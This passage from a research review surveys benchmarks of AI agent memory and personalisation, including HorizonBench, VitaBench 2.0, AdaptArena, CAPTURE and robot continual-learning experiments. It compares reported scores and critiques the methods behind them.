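Two of the papers also vary the task order. In Evo-Memory, simple retrieval succeeded on 77% of ALFWorld tasks when the easier ones came first and 87% when the harder ones came first. ReMem's success rate rose only from 91% to 94%. Wei and colleagues suggest that experience from hard tasks transfers better. This is plausible because a long task can contain the steps of a short one, but comparing only two orders isn't enough to establish it.

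Order had a larger effect in LifeMem, whose normal stream keeps similar environments together. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled all the records, the ALFWorld score fell from 58.2% to 44.0% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 55.2% to 42.5% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek scored 47.0% without any memory, so it did worse with shuffled records than with none. Since the records were the same in both orders, the drop presumably came from how LifeMem grouped and summarised them as they arrived. Adding new records in batches of five recovered some of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and all of it with DeepSeek.

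ALFWorld comes first in LifeMem's normal stream, so its final score also shows whether later experience interferes. The earlier scores given here are derived from the relative changes that Qiu and colleagues report. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoSkill's success on ALFWorld fell from about 20% to 7% after the agent had worked through the other environments. LifeMem's rose from about 51% to 58%, although with DeepSeek it fell from 59% to 55%. The agent's weights never changed, so these changes came from what the memory supplied.

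### Robot models that learn by changing their weights

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. It usually learns a new task by imitation, with trainers adjusting its weights until it reproduces recorded demonstrations. This makes it prone to catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is experience replay, in which trainers mix old demonstrations into the new training data. Replay in LifelongAgentBench instead meant putting old transcripts in the prompt.

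Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained two large models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They kept about 20% of the data from each old task for replay. On average, Pi0's success on old tasks was 1.6 points higher at the end than when it first learned them, and GR00T's was 2.7 points lower. Three small networks trained from scratch lost between 12.7 and 24.5 points.

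The resistance to forgetting described in the title depends heavily on replay. Without it, Pi0 lost 70 points on the Object group and GR00T lost 75. Some of the lost ability could be restored quickly, though. In a test with very little replay, Pi0 needed only 6% to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best score on a forgotten task.

Liu and colleagues tested which part of Pi0 was responsible for the forgetting by combining its vision-language part, which interprets images and instructions, with an action part, which produces movements, from a different stage of training. In all four groups, using the newer vision-language part reduced performance on earlier tasks more than using the newer action part did. The model could still produce the old movements fairly well, but the way it interpreted the scene had changed and no longer matched them.

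These tests used the same scenes as the training data. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment, then kept the tasks the same but changed details such as the lighting, camera angle, object layout and wording of the instruction.

| LIBERO group | Average loss on old tasks, original scenes (points) | Average loss, altered scenes (points) |
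|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

A negative loss is an improvement. In altered scenes, success on an old task often fell to almost zero after the robot had learned just one or two more. The loss on LIBERO-10 was probably smaller because the robot had less ability to lose, as its scores on old tasks there were also close to zero. A home robot will rarely see the same scene twice, so the right-hand column is the better guide to how it would perform.

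### Ten tasks on two real arms

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, ran a similar experiment on physical robots. They used two arms with grippers, four cameras and the pretrained model π0.5. Five tasks needed one arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The other five needed both arms, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a bag into a box. People operated the arms to record 500 demonstrations of each one-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task.

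The robot gets partial credit for each step it completes. To hang the cup, the robot has to grasp it, bring it within three centimetres of the peg, try to hook it on, and leave it hanging. Each step is worth a quarter of the score.

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over five tasks, measured after all training had finished. The change columns show how scores on the first four tasks had changed since the robot had just learned each one.

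| Training | One-arm score | Change on earlier tasks | Two-arm score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| All five tasks mixed together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| One task after another | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

Without replay, the robot scored zero on hanging the cup, meaning it failed even to grasp the cup. With replay, it scored 95. Replay supplied one training batch in five. By the paper's formula, the robot could rehearse 25 of the original 500 demonstrations of each earlier one-arm task while it learned the fifth task. With only about two demonstrations of each, there was still no average loss, and with one, the loss was about nine points.

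Earlier tasks also seemed to help with later ones. The model trained with replay scored 11.4 points higher on new one-arm tasks than the models trained on each task separately. Most of this gain came from folding the towel, where the separate model scored only 52. But the model trained on all five tasks mixed together scored 92 on the towel, so the benefit may come from more varied training, regardless of order.

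Replay also beat mixed training with the same number of training steps. In the one-arm stream, nearly all of that lead came from the button task, where replay scored 100 and mixed training scored 33.3. The two-arm result is more convincing because replay led on all five tasks.

Finally, the researchers alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks in one sequence of ten. With the original replay settings, training on one-arm tasks reduced performance on the two-arm tasks. They then used replay for 30% of batches and sampled two-arm demonstrations twice as often as one-arm ones, which cut the average drop in score on earlier tasks to 2.7 points. They chose these settings after seeing the problem on the same ten tasks, so other tasks might need different ones. All the results come from one training seed, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts are behind each score.

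### A correct memory and a bad gripper

In ALFWorld, the agent picks up an object by typing "take". It can learn which steps to perform and in what order, but it can't accidentally drop anything. The robot experiments include dropped cups and missed buttons, but the robots store what they learn in their weights, so the experiments don't show whether a robot can improve by using notes or records of its past attempts.

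Combining the two would be harder than it sounds, because poor motor control can hide the benefit of memory. Suppose a robot gets one attempt to fetch a mug. It goes to the right cupboard 30% of the time without memory and 90% of the time with it. If it usually fails to grip the mug, its success rate will be low in both cases.

| Gripper works | Success without memory | Success with memory | Gain (points) |
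|---|---|---|---|
| Every time, as in a text simulator | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| Half the time | 15% | 45% | 30 |
| One time in ten | 3% | 9% | 6 |

The memory is equally good in all three rows, but with the worst gripper and 20 attempts in each condition, there is about a one-in-three chance that the robot with memory does no better than the one without. Subtracting the stateless score doesn't solve this, because a bad gripper reduces both scores by the same factor and so shrinks the difference between them. Subtraction removes only difficulty that lowers both scores by the same amount.

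A motor problem can also look like forgetting. Before π0.5's output reaches the arms, software scales it to a range of movement taken from the training data. Zhu and colleagues found that the robot did best when this range stayed fixed throughout. In one comparison, they trained the model on each task with that task's own range, but tested it on every task with the first task's range. The wrong range can make an arm stop short of a cup even if the model has learned the reach correctly.

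Scoring each step separately helps with both problems. If testers record whether the robot went to the right cupboard, the scores are 30% and 90% however bad the gripper is. They can measure the grip by starting the robot in front of the mug.

Separate scores would also help the memory system. A robot that finds the right cupboard but drops the mug may record the whole attempt as a failure. Some systems, such as Wu and colleagues' LLMA-Mem, rank stored procedures partly by success rate, so they could rank correct directions to the mugs low because of gripper failures.

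## HorizonBench: user preferences that change without being stated

Researchers can test a conversational assistant's memory with questions alone, because it has no gripper whose performance could obscure how well it remembers. In the two usual tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the assistant answers questions about facts in a long record of past chats. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 such questions. In one, the user mentions while talking about audiobooks that their commute takes 45 minutes each way, and the assistant has to recall how long it is. Other questions involve facts that change. For example, a user talks about a family trip to Hawaii and later about one to Paris, and the assistant has to say where the most recent trip was, but the user states the new fact as plainly as the old one.

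At first, models struggled to find facts in a long record. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly from the relevant sessions alone, but only 60.6% from full histories of about 115,000 tokens. Better systems have closed most of that gap. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5-mini run repeated keyword searches over the raw chat logs. It scored 93.2% on a subset of those histories and 89.3% on a subset of much longer ones. But in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored only 58% with Qwen-3.5-9B and 66% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

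Scores on LoCoMo have even less room to rise. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists 41.4% for the best retrieval method in the original paper, 87.9% for people, and a developer-reported 91.6% for the current version of Mem0. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) found mistakes in the benchmark's answers to 99 of 1,540 questions, which would limit a perfect system to about 93.6%. When penfieldlabs gave the LLM judge deliberately wrong answers that stayed on topic, the judge accepted 63% of them, so some high scores may reflect lenient judging.

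### Facts that expire without a correction

Suppose a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, so the assistant has to infer it from the injury. If it only recalls the earlier statement, it will give bad advice about the commute.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 cases like this one and asked about each in three ways. In half of the cases, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the effect is indirect, as with the broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models without an added memory system, with an average of 55.2%:

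| How the question treats the old fact | Same fact changes (%) | Indirect effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it still holds | 92 | 69 |
| Assumes that it still holds | 30 | 14 |
| Doesn't mention it, but the answer depends on it | 71 | 55 |

The model usually identified the change when asked about it directly, but accepted the old fact when the user's question assumed it. LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact. When it had retrieved that evidence, it still answered 99% of the questions wrongly.

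Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, checks old memories whenever a new session arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%, mainly because it rejected false assumptions. But on questions that didn't mention the old fact, it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Tracking current states also gets harder as the history grows. In *MemTrace* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read the full history at successive checkpoints. Between the first two checkpoints and the last two, its accuracy fell by 26 points on questions about current states and by 12.5 points on questions about past states.

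A broken leg rules out cycling, whatever the person's preferences. An event's effect on preferences is less certain, because two people can want different things after the same event.

### A simulated life with an answer key

Real chat logs don't record when or why a user's preferences changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to set a simulated user's preferences at each point over six months, then has language models write conversations to match. The software records the current preference even if the user never mentions it.

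The software links related preferences, so a change in diet can affect the choice of restaurants and then plans with friends. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When one does, a language model writes the event, new values for two to five linked preferences, and a reason for each change. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what they now prefer. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes reveal them.

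Once a preference has gone unexpressed for more than 30 days, the software can generate a conversation in which the best reply depends on it. The conversation becomes a multiple-choice question with five replies, each of which fits the situation but suits a different preference. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

In the paper's worked example, the user is Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September she talks to the assistant about a breakup. She likes its image about calligraphy and asks for "more stories like that". The assistant then compares her recovery to artisans restoring a temple mural. The software records that she likes advice in the form of stories.

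Over the next two months, her life events include a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award. These events change several of her preferences, including the tone and pace she wants from the assistant. By the end of November, the software has recorded that she wants step-by-step plans instead of stories.

On 4 December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day on a vote to rezone her block, and she asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps: an opening line, an example to use and a compromise to end on. Another reply, which describes a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, matches what she said in September but is wrong. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy. The whole history is about 370,000 tokens long.

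The example also shows how fine the distinctions can be. A list of quick tips seems a natural response to someone who wants a jolt of confidence. Nothing in the request makes three steps better than six tips, so the right answer can be determined only from the software's record.

### Scores below chance

HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. The average history has about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested 25 models and gave each model the full history when it fit. Random guessing would score 20%.

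| Model | All questions (%) | Unchanged preferences (%) | Changed preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2 | 45.3 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3 | 27.9 | 25.1 |

Ten models scored below chance because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They showed each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Only 9.4% of candidates passed. This filter removes questions that a model can answer from the wording alone, but it also favours questions in which the most natural-sounding reply is wrong, so a model that ignores the history and picks that reply will do worse than one that guesses at random.

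The scores depend heavily on the selection rule. When Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five models got wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The 52.8% score is useful for comparing models on this set but is a poor guide to how often an assistant would misjudge a real user.

The table also shows that preference changes can account for only part of the difficulty. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. They also got nearly three-quarters of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, even though those required no updating.

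### Choosing the preference that used to be true

Because the old preference is one of the options, Li and colleagues can count how often models choose it. A model that failed to find evidence should spread its mistakes evenly over the four wrong replies, choosing the old preference in 25% of its mistakes. The average across the 25 models was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models retain what the user said but fail to update it.

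That excess is small, and it comes almost entirely from the conversations and questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models used to write the benchmark. In that part, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with 25.7% in the part written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% in the part written by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two parts make up 77% of the benchmark. The 25% reference also assumes that the four wrong replies are equally plausible, which may not be true. Running the same models without the history would show how often they pick the old preference when they have no information about it.

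A smaller experiment with two newer models gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut the history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In another version, they also added one sentence in which the user states the change.

| What the model reads | Median tokens | GPT-6 Astra: correct (%) | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference (%) | Gemini 4 Argon: correct (%) | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference (%) |
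|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| The same, with the change stated | 5,300 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |

With the full history, the old preference accounted for 41% of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's, far more than if the mistakes had been spread evenly. Giving the models the relevant conversations didn't help, so a failure to find them can't be the main problem. Stating the change improved their scores, by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

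GPT-6 Astra still got half of the questions wrong after the user had told it the answer, so something other than a failure to infer the change must have caused those mistakes. The model may have chosen whichever reply seemed best for the moment. On 195 of the questions, Li and colleagues instead added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. This made no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini's 11-point gain from being told the answer may have nothing to do with the answer itself.

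In 91 of the 200 questions, a later conversation expressed the user's new preference. In the other 109, the life event was the only clue to the change. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the first group and 20.2% on the second, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.9% and 51.4%.

### Why searching the record doesn't help

*Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) reports that on LongMemEval, a simple search by meaning put at least one correct session in the top five results 96.6% of the time. On HorizonBench, keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% expected from picking the same number of turns at random.

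A question about how to prepare for a debate shares few words with a conversation about a fire. To search for the fire, the assistant would already have to treat it as possibly relevant. Replacing the full history with search results lowered the score of every model that Li and colleagues tested this way. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 10 points with keyword search and up to 12 with search by meaning.

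Memory systems that process conversations as they arrive could in principle do better, since they can record a change before anyone asks about it. Mem0, one such system, made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, which scored 19.9% with it and 19.3% with the full history. Li and colleagues also had the two newer models write notes from the relevant conversations and told them to record any preference that had changed and why. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 42.0% when they answered from these notes, both lower than when they read the conversations themselves. The comparison didn't include a system such as CUPMem, which rechecks whether old memories still hold.

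### Does the event settle the preference?

The answer key is exact because the software decides how each event changes the user's preferences. The same event can affect real people differently. In another of the paper's examples, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct frameworks. A real person might change this way, but many chief executives would still enjoy the discussion.

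The software's settings strengthen the objection. If 85% of life events don't change preferences, an assistant that hears about an event and sticks with what the user told it will usually be right. This caution looks worse on HorizonBench than it would in ordinary use, because most of the questions concern preferences that did change. The 41% of questions about unchanged preferences do penalise an assistant that assumes too much change, but results aren't reported separately for questions that follow an event that might have changed the preference but didn't.

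Li and colleagues based the 15% figure on a study of 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 events, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

This supports the software's rate of change, with some reservations. Ratings drift even without an event, and the estimate doesn't subtract that drift. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They rated preferences about topics such as food, planning and risk, while Mei Ling's question depends on how an assistant should organise its advice. Most importantly, the study measured how often and by how much preferences change, not whether a fire makes someone want step-by-step plans.

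In a second, more direct check, three people answered 60 questions. For each one, they read what the user had said about the life event, saw the old preference, and chose which of the five values described the user afterwards. The majority answer matched the answer key 86.7% of the time, and 83.3% of the time when the event was the only clue. So people can often make this inference. But they were shown which preference and event to connect, which an assistant has to work out unprompted, and being asked may itself have suggested that something had changed.

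The 25 models averaged only 29.9% even on the 42 questions where all three people agreed with the answer key, so disputable answers don't explain the low scores. Gemini 4 Argon reached 76.2% on these questions with the full history, while GPT-6 Astra got 33.3%.

HorizonBench also supplies the history, so the assistant takes no part in the conversations it learns from. It can't try a plan on Mei Ling in November and see how she reacts, or ask her before the debate whether she would like a plan or a story. With a real user, asking would be sensible after a fire, an award and two months of silence on the subject, and one message would settle the matter. All five options are finished replies, so an assistant that recognises its uncertainty still has to guess.

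## Agents that act on a user's preferences

In HorizonBench, a model only had to choose the reply that suited a user. A personal agent may also have to place an order, where a wrong guess costs the user money. Such agents are already widely used. OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse.

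To act on a preference, an agent has to recognise that something in its memory is relevant to the request, and then complete the task correctly. Two benchmarks from 2026 test both steps.

### Changing preferences in VitaBench 2.0

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 fictional customers in China who order deliveries, visit shops and restaurants, and book travel. Each has about 41 preferences and a sequence of 10 to 20 tasks. The agent has 66 tools for jobs such as searching for shops and paying for orders.

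The agent never sees the list of preferences. Before each task, it receives a new batch of the customer's conversations with an assistant and logs of what the customer searched for, bought and reviewed. About a fifth of these records are misleading, such as orders the customer placed for someone else.

Preferences change between tasks. Over the whole sequence, the average customer gains 36 preferences, drops 7.5 and modifies 4.8. One customer, a teacher in Leshan, initially likes fruit tea. In April she orders a mango drink and remarks that fruit teas taste sweeter these days and only watermelon is still refreshing. The assistant offers to prioritise watermelon, and she agrees. The next day's log includes an order for watermelon tea. The agent should replace "likes fruit tea" with a preference for watermelon. Later tasks also require it to remove her liking for sushi.

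The watermelon change is much easier to spot than those in HorizonBench, because the customer states it. Other changes leave no direct trace in the records. For example, preferences that came with a pregnancy may lapse when it ends. But three-quarters of all changes are additions, which an agent can store without revising what it already has.

Chen and colleagues prepared the records in advance, so the history is supplied to the agent even though the tasks come in sequence. If the agent orders the wrong drink, the mistake does not appear in the next batch.

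### Ordering one dessert

In one task, a 26-year-old customer in Jinzhou asks for a bowl of Cantonese-style dessert soup at room temperature, delivered to her home. The agent can choose from 42 shops, and the order has to meet seven conditions. Four follow from the request, and the other three are only in her history: she likes durian, wants delivery within 30 minutes, and prefers shops with a rating of at least 4.3.

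Two of the shops sell the same durian soup. One has a rating of 5.0 and charges 26 yuan, and the other has a rating of 4.0 and charges 24. Chen and colleagues tested three ways of giving the agent the customer's records:

- the full history
- a written summary of up to about 4,000 tokens, which the model rewrites after each batch
- a search by meaning that returns up to eight passages

When given the full history or the summary, the agent chose the shop rated 5.0 and passed. When it used search, the passages it retrieved mentioned durian but not the rating rule. It ordered from the other shop without checking the rating and scored zero.

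As in HorizonBench, the search missed relevant information that had little to do with the wording of the request. The example doesn't show that the two successful agents used the rating rule, since an agent that always picks the top-rated shop would also have passed. The instructions for generating shops were meant to prevent this by keeping the right shop's rating between 4.0 and 4.6, but this shop's rating is outside that range. The scoring is also strict, since a real customer might be quite happy to get the same soup for two yuan less.

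GPT-4.1 scores each run by reading the conversation and the agent's actions in segments and ticking off the conditions that the agent has met. It also checks whether the final choice fits the customer's preferences. The agent attempts every task four times. These are the average success rates in percent for six of the models:

| Model | Full history | Written summary | Search by meaning | Full history, success in all four attempts |
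|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2 | 44.9 | 43.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 10.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 27.0 | 26.1 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 23.1 | 20.5 | 1.9 |

Most models did worse with search than with the full history, but about half did better with a written summary than with the full history. Chen and colleagues' claim that most models did worse with a memory system is therefore true of search but not of summaries. The summary mostly helped weaker models, which probably have more trouble picking preferences out of a long record. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

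Scores generally fell from the first task to the tenth, so a longer history seems to have made the job harder. The main results don't include a stateless run, so the gain from memory is unknown.

A further test suggests that better memory alone would help only a little. When Chen and colleagues gave the models the correct preferences for each task, the Claude models averaged 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%, compared with 46.0% and 44.1% with the full history. Many of the remaining failures must have other causes. Agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the customer, and GPT-4.1 may have rejected some acceptable orders. Without human scores on the same tasks, it is hard to say how high an agent could realistically score.

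### When the agent should ask

Some tasks also depend on a fact that no record contains. For example, one customer drinks strong coffee in the morning but can handle only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. They ask the agent to order a coffee for a meeting on the 26th but don't give the time. The agent should ask for the time, learn that the meeting is in the afternoon, and send a low-caffeine coffee to the office.

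Chen and colleagues use "proactive" to mean noticing that information is missing and getting it, from the user or by looking it up, before making a decision. The term doesn't include starting a task without a request. The Claude models succeeded on 27.4% of proactive tasks and the DeepSeek models on 27.8%. The paper compares these figures with "personalization" scores of 46.0% and 44.1%, but those match the models' averages over all tasks, including the proactive ones, so the gap between proactive and ordinary tasks must be even wider.

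In ordinary tasks, the agent can't learn the customer's preferences by asking. GPT-4.1, which also plays the customer, isn't given those preferences and is instructed to answer questions about them with phrases like "whatever" or "you decide". It accepts any suggestion that meets the explicit request. This stops the simulated customer from revealing the answer, but a real customer asked "Durian again?" would normally say yes or no. The scores therefore reflect how well an agent infers preferences from records, and probably overstate how often it would get a real customer's order wrong.

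### Inferring preferences from browsing

In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) test web agents that can learn a user's preferences only from past browsing. They invented ten users with 12 preferences each, such as how the user travels, which forum they read, and whether they save products in a wishlist or a shopping cart. To create the browsing history, they told a language model one preference at a time and had it carry out a matching task, such as looking up a driving route for a user who prefers to drive. The agent under test sees screenshots of that session but not the stated preference.

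The agent then gets a new request that doesn't mention the preference, such as how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building. For this user, the right answer is the driving time. Half of the 480 tasks depend on two preferences. For example, to say how long the trip "from here" to an industrial park in Ohio will take, the agent has to know both where the user lives and that they drive.

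Shin and colleagues score personal fit separately from task completion. For completion, software compares the agent's answer, or the state of the web page, with the expected result. For fit, Gemini 3 Flash reads the whole run and judges whether the agent's behaviour matched the user's preference. If a user prefers driving, an agent that selects driving directions and then gets stuck would match the preference but fail the task. The model's judgements agreed well with those of two people who rated 90 of the runs, although both had co-written the paper.

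In the main setting, the agent searches the screenshots for two relevant sessions, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, writes a short summary of the preference they suggest. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in this setting and in three other conditions. The last column gives the share of runs in the main setting that matched the preference.

| Model | No history | Past browsing | All the user's preferences stated | Only the relevant preference stated | Past browsing, preference matched |
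|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.7 | 15.6 | 68.3 | 82.9 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 | 15.0 | 56.0 | 72.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 51.0 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.9 | 11.7 | 41.9 | 62.9 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 9.0 | 11.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7.3 | 10.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 24.6 |

Giving Gemini 3 Pro the user's browsing history raised its score by 7.9 points, compared with 75 points when it was told the relevant preference. The gain from the history came from information about the user. When Shin and colleagues swapped in the history of someone with opposite tastes, the score fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no history.

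Most of the information was lost after the search, which found a relevant session for 71.9% of tasks. Two people who looked through raw sessions could name the preference 85.8% of the time, so the sessions usually contained it. All six agents used GPT-5-nano to find the preference, and replacing it with a stronger model might raise all their scores.

### Matching a preference by luck

When Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour matched the preference, it still completed only 47% of the tasks. Shin and colleagues conclude that agents often infer a preference correctly and then fail to carry it out. They found runs in which the agent clicked the wrong thing or kept returning to the same page. But Gemini 3 Pro completed 83% of tasks when told the preference, so browsing errors are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. In some of the matching runs, the agent probably matched the preference by chance or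 only approximately.

The choice between wishlist and cart supports this. The search found the relevant session for only one of the 20 tasks that tested only this preference, yet the agents matched the preference 63% of the time. The paper treats 63% as the match rate when the agent has found the right session, but a single task can't produce that figure. An agent that knows nothing about the user should match about half the time, because there are only two places to save a product.

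An agent can also complete a task without matching the user's preference. The paper's percentages imply that Gemini 3 Pro completed 75 tasks and that the judge found no match in about 12 of them. Scoring completion and preference match separately is worthwhile, but a match doesn't prove that the agent learned anything about the user.

### Four ways a preference can change

The preferences in AdaptArena stay the same throughout. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study preferences that change, and distinguish four patterns:

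| Pattern | What happens | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | One event replaces the old preference | An engineer becomes a manager and wants short summaries | Replace the old preference |
| Gradual | Evidence builds up over three to five exchanges | A user asks for a little less detail each week | Replace it once the trend is clear |
| Recurring | The user switches back and forth between two preferences | A user wants long reports during each audit and short ones between audits | Keep both and notice which one is current |
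| Dependent on context | Two preferences hold at once in different settings | A user wants brevity in daily meetings and depth in design reviews | Limit each one to its setting |

A memory system that always uses the newest record can handle the first pattern but will keep making mistakes on the last two. Hossain and colleagues' system, CAPTURE, separately stores lasting preferences, preferences tied to a setting, and passing wishes, which fade fastest. If its uncertainty about how to handle new evidence is too high, it asks the user.

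CAPTURE was tested on simulated conversations and scored by how far each chosen reply fell short of the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On abrupt changes, it tied with a system that favours recent records, at 0.26. It did better than that system on recurring changes (0.31 against 0.39) and on changes that depended on context (0.28 against 0.35). In the context-dependent cases, CAPTURE correctly limited the preference to its setting 71% of the time, compared with 4% for StateMem, which replaces any record that a newer one contradicts. Only 96 of the test conversations contained real changes, or about 24 per pattern if they were evenly split, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

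The paper's wider aim is to distinguish real changes of mind from false memories that someone else has planted. CAPTURE makes such tampering harder but does not prevent it.

### Forty people over two to three weeks

Hossain and colleagues also collected histories from 40 people, who each had four to six sessions with an assistant over two to three weeks. The assistant was deliberately neutral and kept no memory of the participants. After each session, participants reviewed the preferences the software had extracted and labelled each one as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers then froze the histories and replayed them to every memory system.

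In these replays, CAPTURE's replies won 67.5% of comparisons with those of a model that had no personalisation, and StateMem's won 63.0%. Participants also rated pairs of replies without knowing which system wrote them, and gave CAPTURE an average of 4.1 out of 5 and StateMem 3.8. CAPTURE's lead over StateMem is modest on both measures but larger than the margin of error.

The researchers replayed fixed histories, so no participant had three weeks of experience using CAPTURE. Participants rated individual replies, and these ratings are weak evidence of what using the system over time would be like. When CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, the answer came from the participant's own labels, so it was always available and consistent with the scoring. A real user might misunderstand the question or get tired of being interrupted.

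### Simulated users compared with people

Most of the results so far depend on simulated users, language models playing people with given preferences. In VitaBench 2.0 a model plays the customer during the task, and in AdaptArena a model produced the browsing history. This is less of a problem for MemoryArena's travel planning, because the instructions include the travellers' wishes.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) pointed out that researchers had rarely compared simulated users directly with real ones in interactive settings. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests.

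Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% at best.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. When playing the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote a short message in 1%, compared with 29%. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would say only that they needed help with a return. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues added a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers, and the simulated customer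 became less realistic overall.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one standard simulated customer would miss this difference.

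Seshadri and colleagues also argue that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. Some of that rise is a selection effect, because a task chosen for five failures will usually look easier on a new attempt, whether the user is simulated or human.

Both studies paired people with only one agent, so they don't show whether tests with simulated users rank agents incorrectly. The overall level of a score, such as Claude Opus 4.6's 50.3% on VitaBench 2.0, is the result most in doubt. The ranking of models might be the same with real customers, but Chen and colleagues didn't involve any. A simulated user can also spoil a test without changing the score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of one that provides its phone number before the agent asks, which removes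 a step the task was meant to test.

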